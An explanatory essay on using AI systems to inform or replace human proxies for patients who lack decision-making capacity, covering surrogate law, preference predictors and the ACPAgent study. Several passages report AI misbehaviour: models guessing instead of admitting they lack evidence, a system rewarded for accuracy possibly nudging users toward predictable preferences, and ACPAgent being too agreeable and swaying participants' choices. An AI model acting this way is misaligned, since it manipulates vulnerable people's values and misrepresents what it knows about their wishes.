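# Should AI systems act as proxies for people who lack decision-making capacity?

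## Who decides for a person who cannot

A proxy decides on behalf of a person who is unable to decide. Hospitals depend on proxies every day, and proxies also make decisions about money, property and living arrangements. The proxy is usually a relative, sometimes someone the person chose in advance, and sometimes a stranger appointed by a court. Since 2014 bioethicists have discussed whether a statistical model could help by predicting what the person would have chosen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have widened the question to whether an AI system should inform the decision, make it, or have no part in it.

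*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. Ms P has spent almost a week on a ventilator in intensive care with respiratory failure and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Low blood pressure and lack of oxygen have damaged her brain, and her kidneys are about to fail. Her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys. They may then have to decide about a feeding tube and a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing. They are trying to remember any conversation that would show what she would want.

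### Capacity and how people lose it

The decision falls to the children because Ms P lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person can have capacity for some decisions but not others. In *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, the law professor Thaddeus Pope gives the example of a patient with fairly severe cognitive deficits who can still decide whether to have an intravenous line, and perhaps who should speak for her, but not whether to join a clinical trial. In the United States, clinicians assess this capacity. Legal capacity is a separate status that only a judge can remove. A doctor who finds that a patient lacks decision-making capacity often cannot override her stated preference until a court has ruled.

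Coma removes capacity for every decision. Delirium, an acute confusion that often accompanies serious illness, comes and goes, and a patient who makes no sense at night may follow a conversation the next morning. Dementia erodes capacity over years, usually starting with the more complex decisions. Someone with psychosis may be able to run a household but unable to weigh a treatment for an illness he does not believe he has. Because some of these conditions pass, Pope advises clinicians to try to restore capacity before they turn to anyone else, though the state of Ms P's kidneys leaves little time for that.

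Incapacity is common in hospitals. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) pooled 58 studies and found that 34% of patients in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric settings lacked capacity to consent to treatment or admission. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* cites a study in which nearly half of patients aged 60 or over needed a proxy. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the writer Stacey Kusterbeck that by current estimates someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions.

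The psychiatric figure is less reliable than the medical one. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most such patients can make treatment decisions, but also showed that the result depends heavily on the test. In one sample of 215 inpatients, a strict cut-off on a standard questionnaire classed about 2% as wholly incapable, while assessors applying Irish legal criteria found that 35% lacked capacity. The result also depends on when patients are assessed. In another study, the share without capacity fell from 24% at admission to 5% at follow-up.

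Doctors also fail to recognise many patients who lack capacity. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a guide for family physicians, cites an analysis of eight studies in which physicians recognised only 42% of the patients whom a formal evaluation found to lack capacity. A proxy, whether human or AI, can start deciding for a patient only after someone notices that the patient needs one.

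### The order of decision-makers

US hospitals follow a rough legal order, set out in Pope's *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making*. Staff look first for the patient's own instructions. An advance directive, made while the person has capacity, records their treatment wishes, their choice of proxy, or both. The part that records treatment wishes is often called a "living will". If Ms P had clearly written whether she would want dialysis in her present condition, her doctors could act on that.

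Otherwise they need a proxy with legal authority. A court may already have appointed a guardian with power over some or all of Ms P's decisions, and if that power covers health care, the guardian decides. Or Ms P may have signed a power of attorney for health care, which names an agent. Most such documents give the agent broad discretion, so if the agent's decision conflicts with the patient's written instructions, the instructions are normally treated as guidance rather than as binding.

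Ms P's children appear to be default surrogates, the relatives or friends whom state law authorises to decide when there is no agent or guardian. Priority usually goes to a spouse or partner, then adult children, then parents, then siblings, and in some states then to other relatives or a close friend. Adult children rank equally. Doctors prefer them to agree, but some states accept a majority. A serious disagreement usually goes to the hospital's ethics committee or, more slowly, to a court.

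An unrepresented patient lacks capacity and has no agent, guardian, or available relative or friend. In an emergency, doctors may presume consent. Otherwise, practice varies. A court can appoint a guardian, which takes time, and in some places the treating doctors decide, alone or with an ethics committee. The legal order for choosing a surrogate can also fail when patients have families. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* reports that at one large academic hospital, prison officials took part in about half of the medical decisions made for incarcerated patients, although many state laws require doctors to rely on a chosen proxy or next of kin.

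### Two standards for the decision

Ms P's children also need a standard for making the choice. Under substituted judgment, a proxy should decide as the person would have decided with capacity. This respects a patient's autonomy after she can no longer exercise it. Under the best interests standard, a proxy should choose what is best for the person. This standard is based on beneficence, the duty to do good. Proxies have often applied it generically, by asking what a reasonable person would want and giving weight to comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of function.

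The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the conventional order of standards for making another person's decisions. A proxy first follows the person's advance directive. Without one, the proxy uses substituted judgment, choosing what the person would have chosen, based on their past choices and values. If the person never had capacity or nobody knows their wishes, the proxy decides according to their best interests. The last two standards overlap in practice, because getting what one cares about is a large part of what makes a life go well. A proxy therefore has reason to give considerable weight to the patient's preferences under either standard, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini et al., 2025) points out.

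What a person would have decided before an illness can conflict with what is good for her now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and who records, while well, that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has the disease, she no longer cares about her intellect in that way, and she enjoys gardening and music. If she then caught pneumonia, a proxy who decided as she would have before the illness would refuse antibiotics, while a proxy who considered what is good for her now would accept them.

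Philosophers have argued over this case for decades. Ronald Dworkin gave authority to the earlier woman, because only she could run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a patient who still values things, such as family ties, keeps her authority even if she needs help acting on them. Better information about the earlier woman would not end the dispute, because both sides already agree on what she wanted.

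### Why so few people leave usable instructions

In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 US adults, 31% reported having a living will or advance directive (Lin and Horowitz, 2025, *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences*). The share rose with age, from 44% of people in their 60s to 64% of those in their 70s and about eight in ten of those 80 and over, so the oldest patients, who are most likely to need a directive, often have one. Among people 70 and over, 78% of those with upper incomes had a directive, compared with 59% of those with lower incomes.

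Younger people also need intensive care. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* followed 748 proxies for intensive-care patients with an average age of 64. Only 40% of the patients had completed an advance directive before they entered hospital. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* found a rate of 11.1% among older adults in South Korea.

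Families sometimes learn a person's wishes through conversation, though perhaps less often than parents suppose. Lin and Horowitz report that 66% of parents aged 65 and over say they have told their adult children what medical care they would want, but only 50% of adults under 65 with a parent that old say a parent has told them. The two groups are not matched pairs of parents and children, so the difference is suggestive at most.

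Even when a person has a directive, it may be of little use. In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) set out five conditions for living wills to work. People must have one, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is deciding, and those people must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider judged these conditions largely impossible to meet, and their best evidence concerns whether people know what they will want. When researchers described the same treatment to 201 older people in different ways, acceptance ranged from 12% to 30%, and 77% changed their minds at least once. A meta-analysis of eleven studies found that almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years.

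*Enough* is a polemic, and its 18% figure for uptake is out of date. But however many people sign forms, their preferences can still change, and their instructions can still fail to fit the decision at hand. Suppose Ms P had written that she wanted no machines if she were permanently unconscious. Her instruction would not cover the dialysis her doctors are proposing, which is meant to keep her alive while they wait to see whether she recovers, because nobody yet knows whether her unconsciousness is permanent.

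Some people leave no instructions because they would rather let others decide. In two large US studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. Fagerlin and Schneider reject living wills as a general policy because the results have not justified the costs, but they exempt powers of attorney, which let a person appoint an agent without writing instructions. Wendler estimates that only about 20% of people have named an agent.

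### A decision about money

The same structure appears outside medicine. For example, a widower in England with advanced dementia has moved into a care home. His pension does not cover the fees, and his house is empty. He can choose between two meals, but he cannot understand what selling the house would mean.

A daughter has no automatic right to sell her father's property. She needs a lasting power of attorney for property and financial affairs, signed by him while he had capacity, which makes her his agent, or "attorney" in English law. Which?'s *Power of attorney registrations still facing delays* explains that a financial power can operate while the person still has capacity, whereas a power over health and welfare takes effect only once he cannot decide. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports 10.6 million powers of attorney on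 the register for England and Wales. If the father never made one, the family can ask the Court of Protection to appoint a deputy, the English counterpart of a guardian.

The standards can conflict here too. Perhaps he always said that the house was for his grandchildren, but selling it would pay for a better room and more attentive care. His daughter may also stand to inherit whatever he does not spend. She is also less likely to have clear guidance than for a medical choice, since only 44% of the older American parents in the Pew survey had told their children where they would want to live if they could not live independently.

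### Where an AI system could enter

An AI system could take four roles in a case like Ms P's. In the most modest, a language model could search her medical records, letters and messages for anything she said about dialysis or life support, and show her children the passages with their dates. Her children would still have to judge what the passages mean.

An AI system could also predict what the patient would choose. In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a population predictor (P3, often written PPP), which infers a patient's likely choice from the choices of people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex and religion. A decade later, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor (P4), which would instead use a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and health records. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*,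 stress that predicting a patient's decision differs from finding one she made in a directive, because even a very accurate prediction remains an inference about a decision she never made.

A system with more influence would issue a recommendation that stands unless a human objects. In his interview with Kusterbeck, Wendler gave the example of a doctor who tells a family that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team will act on the prediction unless the family has reason to think she would want something else. Rid and Wendler distinguished a weak default, which the proxy can override by objecting, from a strong one, which can be overridden only by a compelling reason to think that the prediction contradicts the patient's values. Under either version, a family too tired or too unsure to object has, in effect, accepted the recommendation.

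Finally, an AI system's output could settle the matter, which would make the system an AI proxy. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to give this authority to an "autonomy algorithm" for patients with no legally authorised surrogate. The algorithm would estimate from health records and social media whether the patient would consent. Refolo and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025 and found no working prototype of any preference predictor for clinical use. By March 2026, Funer and Hempeler could cite only the first feasibility studies.

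There are three main views on the role AI should have in these decisions. Some people think AI tools should inform human proxies, because relatives often misjudge what the patient would want and find the responsibility distressing, but they would leave the decision with the human. Others would let an AI system decide in at least some cases, especially for patients who have no one to represent them, if it follows the patient's wishes more faithfully than whoever would otherwise choose. A third group opposes any AI proxy because they think whoever decides for another person must be able to understand that person's reasons and be accountable for the choice. Many of them also expect that doctors and families would soon treat even an advisory prediction as binding.

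## The case for AI tools that inform a human proxy

Supporters of using AI to inform proxies point out that relatives mispredict the patient's choice about a third of the time in experiments, and that in real hospitals, deciding for a patient often leaves them with lasting distress. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites French research in which a third of the relatives who decided for intensive-care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

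Other remedies have had disappointing results. Neither talking to the patient beforehand nor guided exercises meant to clarify her values make relatives better at predicting her choices. In one trial, better communication in intensive care pleased families but did not ease their distress. In another, meetings led by palliative-care staff may have worsened families' post-traumatic symptoms. Howard and colleagues, who include Wendler, attribute much of the distress to not knowing what the patient would want. If they are right, a tool that supplied evidence of her wishes could improve the decision and make it easier to bear, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

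Proxies seem open to the idea. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult, and 21 supported a predictor if it made proxies more accurate. Some wanted it as a starting point, or as a reminder to focus on what the patient would choose. One woman, deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, thought a tool built from other people's answers might make her feel less alone. But nearly all insisted that the proxy should decide whether and how to use it, and five feared it might be used to deny patients expensive care.

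Relatives who feel sure of the patient's wishes suffer less, even though they are often wrong. An AI prediction that contradicts a confident husband might lead to a decision closer to his wife's wishes but leave him feeling worse about it.

On this view, the human proxy stays responsible for the decision. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want families to be free to ignore the tool unless the patient is known to have wanted it used. They also want families to receive counselling on what its output means. They see some value in a family member disagreeing with the tool. A daughter who wants a treatment that the tool predicts her mother would refuse has to explain why, and she may find that she is thinking about her own grief or about money. They concede that this could add to her stress.

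### How a population predictor works

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) outlined a P3 under another name before Rid and Wendler's 2014 proposal.

To build a P3, researchers first ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various hypothetical illnesses. They also record each person's characteristics. In Rid and Wendler's version, as Funer and Hempeler summarise it, these include age, sex, religion, education, occupation, marital status, general attitudes and experience of illness. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with each choice. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters her condition and characteristics, and the model estimates the share of similar people who would accept the treatment.

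Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who catches pneumonia. If a survey showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would refuse them too, though that prediction would be wrong for one in ten such men.

Their own trial version was much cruder. They had no data on how characteristics affect choices, so they applied a single rule to everyone: a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. Under that rule, Ms P would have dialysis if her doctors saw at least that chance of recovery. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule predicted treatment choices about as well as relatives did.

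### How a personalised predictor would work

A P3 doesn't help a patient whose preferences differ from those of people like her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She depends on artificial nutrition, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want it to continue. A P3 might predict that most young women of her background would refuse it. Her own writing might show that she would accept it, which a P4 is meant to detect.

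Consent comes first. Ideally, S would have said while she was well whether she wanted a P4, which data it could use, and how much weight it should have against her family's view. If she hadn't, her husband might give permission, or the developer might use only what she had made public. In 2024, Earp and colleagues left open whether anyone could proceed without any consent. By 2026, they wanted explicit permission from the patient or a proxy for each type of data, at least at first.

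Besides emails, posts and medical records, the data could include shopping and browsing histories. People could also answer questions at a check-up about hypothetical treatments, or make a series of forced choices between things they care about. Once S had lost capacity, her relatives could answer questions about her.

The developer then has to give this material to a language model. Earp and colleagues proposed fine-tuning, which trains the model further on S's text, adjusting its internal settings so that its output reflects hers. Repeating some of the text during training gives it more influence, so her medical records could count for more than her shopping records. The alternative is prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and includes S's text in the input along with the question.

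Finally, a doctor describes S's condition, her prospects and the options. Earp and colleagues want the model to predict which treatment she would choose, how far she would want her family involved and how certain she would be, and to give reasons. In their 2026 paper, they imagine a model that predicts that a patient called John would not want to live if he could not communicate with his family. It cites an email of 6 June 1990 in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive the way a friend's father was after a stroke. John's family could look up the email and decide how much a remark from 1990 should count.

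It is not obvious whether a P4 should predict what a patient would choose or what her deeper values support. A patient with a morbid fear of needles, for example, might have refused an intravenous drug that she had good reason to want. Earp and colleagues would have the model follow her deeper values and recommend the drug. That seems humane, but it makes the tool harder to check, because it is much easier to compare a prediction with a person's choices than with her deeper values.

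In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) blame poor design more than the technology for hospitals' failure to adopt any patient preference predictor. They argue that developers have been building elaborate copies of advance directives, which produce a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the time available and the people involved. The National University of Singapore team behind NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* is building a version that learns from a person's answers to scenarios and shows which values lie behind each suggestion.

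### Marchegiani's dilemma

Some critics accept that AI should inform proxies but think that prediction is the wrong way to do it. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues as follows:

1. A P4 has two aims. It should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should do so on the basis of values that she herself expressed. Without the second aim it has no ethical advantage over a P3.
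2. A fine-tuned model produces text of the kind the patient was likely to write. Writing like her is different from choosing like her, so the model can achieve both aims only if her records contain something that bears on the decision.
3. Her records either contain such material or they do not.
4. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to look at it directly, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and the tone.
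5. If they do not, the model answers anyway. It falls back on general patterns in its original training data, much as a P3 relies on other people's choices, but the family will take the answer for something personal.

A P4 is therefore unnecessary when the evidence exists, and without that evidence it is misleading. To spare families from reading through decades of messages by hand, Marchegiani proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, which finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word, each with its date, context and a link to the original.

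Mr D, an invented patient, is a retired joiner of 74. A stroke has left him unable to speak or swallow, and his doctors expect him to need full-time care. His wife and son must decide whether he should have a feeding tube. Between 2011 and 2015 he told friends from church, in dozens of private messages, that only God should end a life. In 2021, after visiting a friend in a nursing home, he wrote to his brother, "If I end up like Ron, let me go." In 2024, before a hip operation, he texted his son that he would put up with anything to see his granddaughter start school.

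The retriever's software cuts Mr D's messages into short passages and attaches the date and source to each. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the doctor enters the question, a language model rewrites it as two statements, one accepting the tube and one refusing it. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and gives the family two short lists. They can see that Mr D's remark about Ron is more recent than the church messages. They may also know that Ron had advanced dementia and that the granddaughter started school in September.

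A fine-tuned P4 would probably answer that Mr D would accept the tube. Marchegiani expects such a model to favour whatever view appears most often, and the church messages far outnumber the others. Giving private messages extra weight would not help, since all of these messages are private. His family would get one sentence that they could not reliably trace to its source. If Mr D had written only about fishing and football, the P4 might still give an answer, whereas the retriever would return nothing useful and his family would know they had no evidence.

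The retriever involves more interpretation than this comparison suggests. Someone has to decide how many passages it shows, and which passages it finds depends partly on how a language model words the two statements. In Marchegiani's sample output, registering as an organ donor appears as evidence against life support, although it concerns what happens after death. The tool also leaves the family to settle any conflict in the evidence. Marchegiani regards that as a strength, because the conflict is real, but the tool offers little relief to relatives who find the decision unbearable. But it is not specific to medicine, so the widower's daughter could use the same kind of search to find what her father had written about his house.

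### Does the dilemma hold?

The third premise is the weak point, because evidence comes in degrees. A person's records may contain many faint clues but no clear statement. Suppose a woman never wrote about life support, but she refused lifts from neighbours, left hospital early after two operations, and complained for years about a sister who fussed over her. None of these facts shows that she would refuse a ventilator, but together they might be some evidence that she would.

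A prediction can have good support even when no single passage would persuade anyone. Suppose the odds that she would refuse start out even, and there are five clues, each 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse as among people who would accept. One clue raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 60%. Five independent clues multiply the odds by about 7.6 (1.5 to the fifth power), which raises the probability to 88%. Real clues overlap, because one stubborn streak can produce all of them, so the true figure would be lower.

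Marchegiani replies that the figure of 1.5 has to come from other people, so the P4 is a P3 again. This is partly true, but it is also true of relatives. A son who reasons that his mother would hate a nursing home because she never let anyone drive her to the shops is using what he knows about people in general, but his reasoning is still about her.

Marchegiani could also answer that the retriever should show the faint clues and let the family combine them. Her design would probably miss many of them, because it searches for passages close in meaning to a statement about life support, and a complaint about a fussy sister is not. A better search might find such passages, but somebody would still have to weigh them, and experiments would have to show whether a model or a family does that better. Marchegiani concedes in a note that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question.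 She adds that a P4 would have to beat the retriever by a wide margin to make up for being harder to check.

Her technical argument is also weaker now. Earp and colleagues support the P4 with a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, in which models given a two-hour interview with a person could reproduce many of that person's survey answers. Marchegiani objects that the researchers put the interview into the prompt, and that years of messages would not fit. But *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a profile by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists an input limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for that model, or about 1,500 A4 pages. At 500 words a page, someone who wrote 500 words a day would take about four years to fill it. For a longer record, a search could pick out the relevant passages first.

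Prompting also avoids much of what she dislikes about fine-tuning. The messages can keep their dates and recipients, and the model can quote them, so the family can check each quotation against the original. However, a model may read a record poorly even if the whole record fits in its prompt. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer professional questions about long documents. The best model met every criterion on only 33.2% of the tasks. This standard is strict, since one missed point fails a whole task, but one missed message could matter just as much to Mr D.

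A P4 built this way looks a lot like Marchegiani's retriever with a prediction added at the end. The family could read the passages first, then decide whether to ask for the prediction.

The dilemma is weakest when the data are answers that people gave for this purpose. Marchegiani thinks it is strongest there, because a woman's family can read her answers themselves, and she could have used the time to write an advance directive. But the scenarios people respond to rarely match the emergency that later arises. Suppose she answered 20 questions about trading survival against independence and pain. She accepted a ventilator when she had a good chance of going home, and refused it when she faced permanent care. Her actual illness offers a one-in-three chance of going home after months of treatment. None of her answers covers that case, but the pattern across all 20 is considerable evidence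 about what she would want. A model could estimate from her own choices how she weighs these outcomes, which her family could not do by reading the list.

One drawback is that people have to answer the questions while they are well, and most have not completed a directive. Earp and colleagues admit that a P4 would meet similar barriers. They doubt that spending the money on directives instead would achieve much, because uptake has been limited for decades and a review found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. A P4 could also draft a directive for someone who still has capacity, who could then correct it. She would then have made the decision herself, which Funer and Hempeler rank above any prediction.

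### Answers without evidence

Marchegiani's fifth premise, that a model answers whether or not it has evidence, can be checked against current models. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The firm also calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of refusing on the questions it doesn't get right.

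The rates vary widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of such questions at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 25% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model.

So Marchegiani is right about some of the most capable models, but if she means that every model must behave this way, she is wrong, because a developer could choose one that guesses less. Even so, a model that rarely guesses on factual questions may still guess about patients. It may abstain when asked for an obscure date, but it can nearly always produce a plausible answer about what a 74-year-old joiner would want, because it was trained on so much text by and about men like him. A hospital would need to run its own test, which could involve removing the relevant passages from volunteers'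 records and counting how often the tool reports that it has too little information.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised a related worry that a fine-tuned model might revert to the most common view in its original training data and contradict the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model, and that only testing will settle it. In 2024 they already warned that language models sound confident whether or not their answers are well founded, and suggested that a P4 should indicate how uncertain its predictions are.

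Stating where the answer comes from may matter more. A tool could report that nothing in Mr D's messages bears on feeding tubes and that about 70% of similar men would refuse one. The 70% figure is a population prediction, and it would not mislead anyone because the tool would present it as one.

### Prompts, privacy and social media

Small changes in the wording of a question can change a language model's answer. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin points out that even politeness and punctuation can have substantial effects, and that wording that works for one model may fail for another. A patient's treatment should not depend on how a doctor phrases a question.

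Earp and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem. They propose systematic testing of prompts, training for the people who write them, and methods that combine the answers to several wordings. They add that people are sensitive to wording too, as Fagerlin and Schneider's evidence on living wills showed. This is a good but partial reply. A tool could word the question in 20 ways and tell the family if the answer kept changing. But there are several reasonable ways to build a P4, and Sharadin asks how a doctor should choose between them if they disagree. Testing more wordings on each version would not settle that. The best guide would be a record of how well each version's predictions match what people with capacity say they would choose.

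Sharadin also worries that a system that developers reward only for accurate predictions could succeed by nudging its users towards preferences that are easier to predict, as he thinks video recommendations may do. It cannot do this to a patient who is already unconscious, but the risk is greater with the Singapore version, because people would talk through their values with it while they are still well.

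On privacy, the bioethicist Jeffrey Berger asks who should have access to a patient's texts and emails, and whether better decisions justify going through them. Earp and colleagues answer that people have a right to share their data as well as to protect it, so they can give permission in advance. A hospital could also run an open model on its own computers, which would keep Mr D's messages away from technology firms but not from his wife. If he never gave permission and she gives it for him, she may read things that he chose not to tell her. The friends and relatives who wrote to him have not agreed to have their messages read either.

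The retriever makes this worse, as Marchegiani admits, because it displays messages word for word. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. A P4 that gives only a prediction reveals less, but nobody can check it. If it also quotes its evidence, it has the same problem as the retriever. Families will have to give up some privacy or some ability to check the results, and the patient is the best person to choose which.

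Social media is the most doubtful source of data. Several critics observe that people tailor their posts to an audience. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 does not need social media, that people also tailor what they say when they discuss advance directives with their families, and that some people express themselves more freely online. For the last point they cite research that links feeling able to show one's "true self" on Facebook with more frequent and more personal posts, but this does not show that posts reveal whether someone would want a ventilator. Their first reply is the strongest, because a developer who has interviews, medical records or answers to scenarios can leave the posts out.

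## The case for letting an AI system decide

Some writers would let an AI system's output settle the decision, not just inform it, and they give two separate arguments. The argument from consent is that an adult with capacity may appoint a trusted friend as her agent, so she should be free to appoint an AI system instead. The argument from need is that some patients have nobody, and strangers now decide for them. Ms P could have made such an appointment while she was well, but an unrepresented patient typically never appointed anyone, so the argument from need can't rely on his consent.

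### Appointing a system by choice

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, describes "roboagents", chatbots that a patient authorises to make her medical decisions if she loses capacity. The essay considers several kinds, including a personal AI companion and a chatbot not trained on her values. It discusses the tensions roboagents would create over autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and doctors' well-being, and calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance.

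The argument from consent is that a person's choice could authorise an AI system in the same way that it authorises a human proxy. If Ms P had named her sister in a power of attorney, her sister's authority would have come from that choice. Nobody would have tested whether the sister could predict what Ms P wanted, and the appointment would have stood even if a cousin could predict it better. If a choice is enough to authorise a sister who may well be wrong, it could arguably also authorise a system that Ms P had used for years. She might even know more about how the system would decide than about how her sister would, because she could put 50 hypothetical cases to it in an evening and few sisters would answer that many. This argument does not settle whether the law allows such an appointment.

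The argument also covers a chatbot that has not been trained on the patient, though that seems a stranger choice. Many patients would leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor, even though the doctor may know little about their values. A patient could likewise prefer a well-informed outside judgement to a prediction of what she would have chosen. The chatbot would then apply something like the best interests standard, and its idea of a good outcome would come largely from its developer. An AI companion has a different weakness, because the years of conversation that teach it about her also give it influence over her.

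Either appointment leaves it unclear exactly what Ms P has appointed. A developer may replace a model several times in ten years, and the new version may answer the same 50 cases differently, whereas a sister remains the same person even as she changes. Ms P would have to appoint one version and hope that someone keeps it running, or trust whoever updates it.

### What happened when people trained one

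A study in Singapore came close to trying this. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues built an advance care planning (ACP) prototype called ACPAgent and asked 15 people to train it as their own proxy for decisions about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). All were over 40, and most had personal or family experience of serious illness. Six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

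Participants first chose their most important daily activities and goals of care, such as independence or avoiding suffering. They then rated, from 1 to 10, how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost. Next, they considered five scenarios: a treatable infection, incurable cancer, severe side effects from chemotherapy, a costly move to a nursing home, and the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each scenario, they recorded whether they would want CPR, and then saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons. They said whether they agreed and what it had overlooked, and the software put those comments into the prompt for the next scenario. This "training" involved no fine-tuning. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best systems, and it used only the latest round of answers.

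ACPAgent's recommendation matched the participant's own first choice in 56 of 75 decisions, or about 75%. In another nine, it recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then accepted its reasoning. Including those nine, participants agreed with the recommendation in 65 decisions, or 86.7%, but this higher figure overstates how well ACPAgent predicted their choices.

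Even that result owed little to the training. A rule that gave everyone CPR in the first two scenarios, where the outlook was better, and withheld it in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices without using any information about the person. The rule benefits from hindsight, and a study of 15 people is too small to distinguish 53 matches from 56 with any confidence. Still, the result is weak evidence that ACPAgent had captured anyone's values. A current model with access to years of someone's messages might do much better.

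In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, who leads the team, cautions against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success. He says people may just go along with a machine, or the model may be too agreeable. One participant found ACPAgent too agreeable and wished it had been more critical.

### Whose values result?

The nine reversals are a problem for the argument from consent. A 51-year-old man who was new to advance care planning chose differently from ACPAgent in each of the last three scenarios, then changed his mind and followed its recommendation each time, twice to accept CPR and once to refuse it. A 60-year-old woman said that ACPAgent gave her words for what she was feeling. Choo worries that someone who adopts a model's phrasing may also adopt its position, and then be unable to tell which of her values are her own. Asia Research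 News calls this "authorship blur".

People influence each other in the same way. If a husband talks his wife into refusing CPR, her refusal still counts, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons. But a popular AI companion could push thousands of people in the same direction without any of them noticing. ACPAgent suggests a partial safeguard, since it recorded each person's choice before giving its own view. A system could record a person's answers both before and after giving its view, so that a doctor could see what she wanted before the system influenced her.

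Some participants also expected too much, asking for forecasts of how much pain they would feel or how long the family's savings would last. Sim and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply such information. A person who appoints an AI proxy because she thinks it can predict these things has misunderstood what it can do, which weakens her consent.

### What participants would let it do

Sim and colleagues sort the participants' ideas about ACPAgent into four roles. It could help a person work out her values, teach her about these decisions by rehearsing them, act as her legal proxy, or act as a proxy whose decisions need a human's approval. Participants often moved between these roles as they talked.

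Some participants supported the stronger roles partly because of bad experiences with people. One man's mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A 62-year-old woman who had nobody she trusted to decide for her preferred ACPAgent to doctors and sometimes to relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Another participant, a widow, hoped ACPAgent would spare her children the decision and the guilt. She chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, so that her children would know somebody had tried.

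Others did not want ACPAgent to make the final decision. One man accepted its recommendation in four of the five scenarios but said a bot could not make such a painful decision. A woman who trusted it because she had trained it still wanted a human witness. She said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it.

Sim and colleagues favour using AI as an advocate for the next five to ten years. It would repeat a person's wishes and argue for them, while humans made the decision. An advocate would have helped the man who panicked by reminding him of his mother's request at the moment he forgot it. It would do less for someone with no relatives, unless the doctors had to listen to it.

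### Patients who have nobody

An unrepresented patient has no relative or agent whom an AI system would displace. In *Robot Surrogates* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, Thaddeus Pope points out that the doctor, committee or public guardian who decides for such a patient is a stranger, and so less likely than a relative or agent to choose in line with the patient's values. Even a system that predicts preferences no better than a relative might therefore be a great improvement. In research cited by Howard and colleagues, physicians predicted patients' preferences even less accurately than families did, which supports part of this argument. Choo likewise writes in Asia Research News that for a growing number of people, the choice is "AI versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them".

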